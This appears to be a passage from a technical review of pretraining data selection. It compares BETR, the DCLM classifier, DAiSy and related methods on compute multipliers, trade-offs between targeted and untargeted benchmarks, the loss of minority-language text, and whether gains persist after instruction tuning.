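| Selection | Average of ten | ARC-Easy | PIQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 2.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| BETR, the ten tested benchmarks | 4.7 | 17.9 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
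| BETR, 39 other benchmarks | 3.1 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

BETR has a multiplier of 1.8 over the DCLM classifier when it targets the tested benchmarks. The multiplier is 2.5 on a second pool, Nemotron-CC, in which a language model wrote almost a third of the text by rephrasing web pages. The gains are largest on subjects such as school science, where the relevant knowledge is in particular documents. They are small on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, perhaps because any text teaches a model to interpret pronouns.

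These multipliers count only training FLOPs, but including the FLOPs used for selection would change them little. If the sampled pages average a thousand tokens and the encoder has a few hundred million parameters, embedding them takes roughly $10^{19}$ FLOPs. That is about 0.2% of the compute needed to train a 7B model on 140 billion tokens, though it would equal the total training compute of the smallest runs. The classifier adds almost no compute.

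### Benchmarks outside the target

The same team also tested 7B models, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, on all 49 benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Selection | Ten benchmarks, RefinedWeb | 39 others, RefinedWeb | Ten benchmarks, Nemotron-CC | 39 others, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 44.2% | 64.9% | 45.0% |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8% | 46.3% | 65.9% | 50.4% |
| BETR, ten benchmarks | 66.5% | 44.2% | 67.5% | 48.5% |
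| BETR, 39 others | 65.0% | 46.4% | 66.6% | 50.6% |

On the RefinedWeb pool, selecting data to target the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 3.2 points but did not raise scores on the other 39 tasks. On Nemotron-CC, the same method gained 3.5 points on the untargeted tasks but scored almost two points below the DCLM classifier on them. This comparison may favor the DCLM classifier, because the 39 tasks come from evaluation suites built for the DCLM project, whose researchers chose the classifier's examples by testing candidates against benchmarks.

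Selecting data for a narrower target hurts performance on other tasks more. 7B models trained on 140 billion tokens selected to match a single benchmark got the best or nearly the best score on that benchmark. But for five of the ten benchmarks targeted, the average score over all ten was lower than with unfiltered text. A model trained on text matched to PIQA scored 27.0% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while a model trained on text matched to MMLU scored 53.0%.

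Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a much simpler measure, the cross-entropy between the word frequencies of a benchmark and those of the training text:

$$-\sum_{w} Q(w)\log P(w) = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Here $Q(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in the benchmark and $P(w)$ is its frequency in the training text. They kept between 20% and 100% of the DCLM corpus, dropping the documents that matched seven target benchmarks least, and trained a 1.34B-parameter model on 70 billion tokens of each version. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost exactly linearly as cross-entropy fell, by about 14 points per bit. Accuracy on four other tasks showed no trend. When they removed the training documents that shared long phrases with the benchmarks, then selected and trained again, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained, so the gain doesn't come mainly from memorised test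 questions. They describe the gains as an upper bound because the selection method was given the target benchmarks in advance.

Larger budgets may soften the trade-off because they favour looser filters. With BETR on Nemotron-CC, the best share of tokens to keep rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs to 30% at $10^{23}$. If the fitted curves are extended, the best share would reach 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs for Nemotron-CC and about $10^{30}$ for RefinedWeb. These estimates are more than four orders of magnitude apart, so neither should be treated as a forecast, but both curves imply that the best training text for a large model is less specialised than for a small one.

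### What a selector throws away

An average over benchmarks can rise while some users' text is nearly absent from training. Fan and Jaggi gave DAiSy a target with equal shares of exam questions in French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. Chinese made up about 39% of the pool's tokens but about 80% of the tokens DAiSy trained on at $\lambda = 16$. Loss on held-out web text rose from 2.879 to 3.390, and only Chinese improved steadily among the six languages. The average loss on the exam questions barely changed (3.500 against 3.526), as did accuracy, which stayed within about three points of guessing.

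A balanced target failed to protect the other languages because the selector ranks every document by a single score. A selector can raise a combined score by choosing documents that greatly improve results in one language. DAiSy did better at $\lambda = 64$, with an exam loss of 3.362, but its German exam loss was higher than that of standard training at every setting.

Changing the target to highly rated web pages in the six languages helped more. DAiSy then took 25% to 30% of its tokens from Chinese and lowered exam loss to 3.244. Training on a random sample of such pages gave 3.274, so a static quality filter achieved most of that gain. Both methods still had higher loss on general web text than standard training.

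Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes a more direct safeguard, used to train a 120-billion-parameter model grown in stages from 2 billion. The pipeline selected data with OPUS, using a mostly English target set, and nine Indian scripts together made up less than 4% of the corpus. Shravan expected the scorer to reject text in those scripts, along with specialised code and reasoning examples. The pipeline therefore reserved 8% of every batch for data that bypassed the scorer, with 6% for Indian languages and 2% for reasoning, code and instructions.

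Protecting this much data need not reduce efficiency much. If each selected token is worth 1.5 random tokens and each protected token is worth one, the average value per token falls from 1.5 to 1.46. Shravan also switched off the scorer for the whole 9B stage because the remaining text included a lot of LaTeX and assembly code, which an English target set would also undervalue.

The argument for the safeguard is stronger than the evidence that it worked. Held-out loss fell with scale for every Indian script, but Shravan did not train a comparison model without the protected share. A bug also raised that share to around 57% of each batch for about 23,000 steps of the 9B stage, so the low losses may be due more to the extra data than to the planned 8%.

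Static filters can also discard minority text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often under-represented in open pretraining corpora, and notes that the block list used to build C4 removes it disproportionately. A benchmark average or loss on the filtered corpus would not reveal such an omission, so detecting it requires a separate test on the affected text.

### After instruction tuning

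Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining, so a gain matters most if it lasts through the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions. Fan and Jaggi tuned their 720M models on a public set of instructions and answers for up to five passes, lowering the learning rate to zero before each measurement. The table shows each model's best result across those passes. The first two columns show average scores on seven reasoning benchmarks, one with the questions in plain text and the other with them in the chat format used for tuning. The last column shows accuracy on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

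| Pretraining text | Plain prompts | Chat format | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.0% | 46.6% | 35.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.0% | 50.4% | 34.9% |
| DAiSy, λ = 4 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 36.8% |
| DAiSy, λ = 16 | 51.9% | 50.8% | 37.3% |
| DAiSy, λ = 64 | 52.7% | 51.2% | 36.8% |

Most of the lead from data selection survived tuning. With plain prompts, DAiSy at $\lambda = 16$ led standard training by 5.0 points before tuning and by 3.9 after five passes. At $\lambda = 64$, a lead of 2.4 points remained. FineWeb-Edu kept about as much of its lead as DAiSy, and the two are too close to rank from single runs. Selection made little difference to instruction following.

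The data for these DAiSy models was selected with educational web pages as the target. Fan and Jaggi did not tune the models whose target was benchmark questions, though those had the largest gains and are the most likely to have learned something narrow. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether their gains would last, as does *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. The best additional evidence is from *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which reports that continued training on a small, heavily filtered set of German text improved both pretraining benchmark scores and later instruction following, even after seven passes over the text.

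### Which yardstick should count?

The argument for judging a selector by its target task is that people don't train models to predict the average web page. A hospital that wants medical answers should prefer the model that gives them, even if it predicts shopping listings badly. On this view, a rise in web loss is an expected result of specialisation, and the compute multiplier should be measured on the chosen task.

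A benchmark usually stands in for an ability, and a selector can improve the benchmark score more than the ability. BETR's results give a rough estimate of the difference. On the ten standard benchmarks, its multiplier over unfiltered text was 4.7 when it selected data for those benchmarks and 3.1 when it selected data for the 39 others, so targeting the test benchmarks inflated the multiplier by about half. The 3.1 figure is the better guide for a developer who wants a generally capable model, though it is still somewhat generous because the two sets of benchmarks include similar kinds of question.

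Even that figure is relative to lightly cleaned text. Compared with the DCLM classifier, BETR aimed at other benchmarks has a multiplier of only about 1.2 on the RefinedWeb pool and 1.6 on Nemotron-CC. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a likely reason. It argues that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale, and that small sets of excellent text lack the diversity pretraining needs. Once a filter has removed the bad text, further selection mostly determines which abilities the model will be best at.
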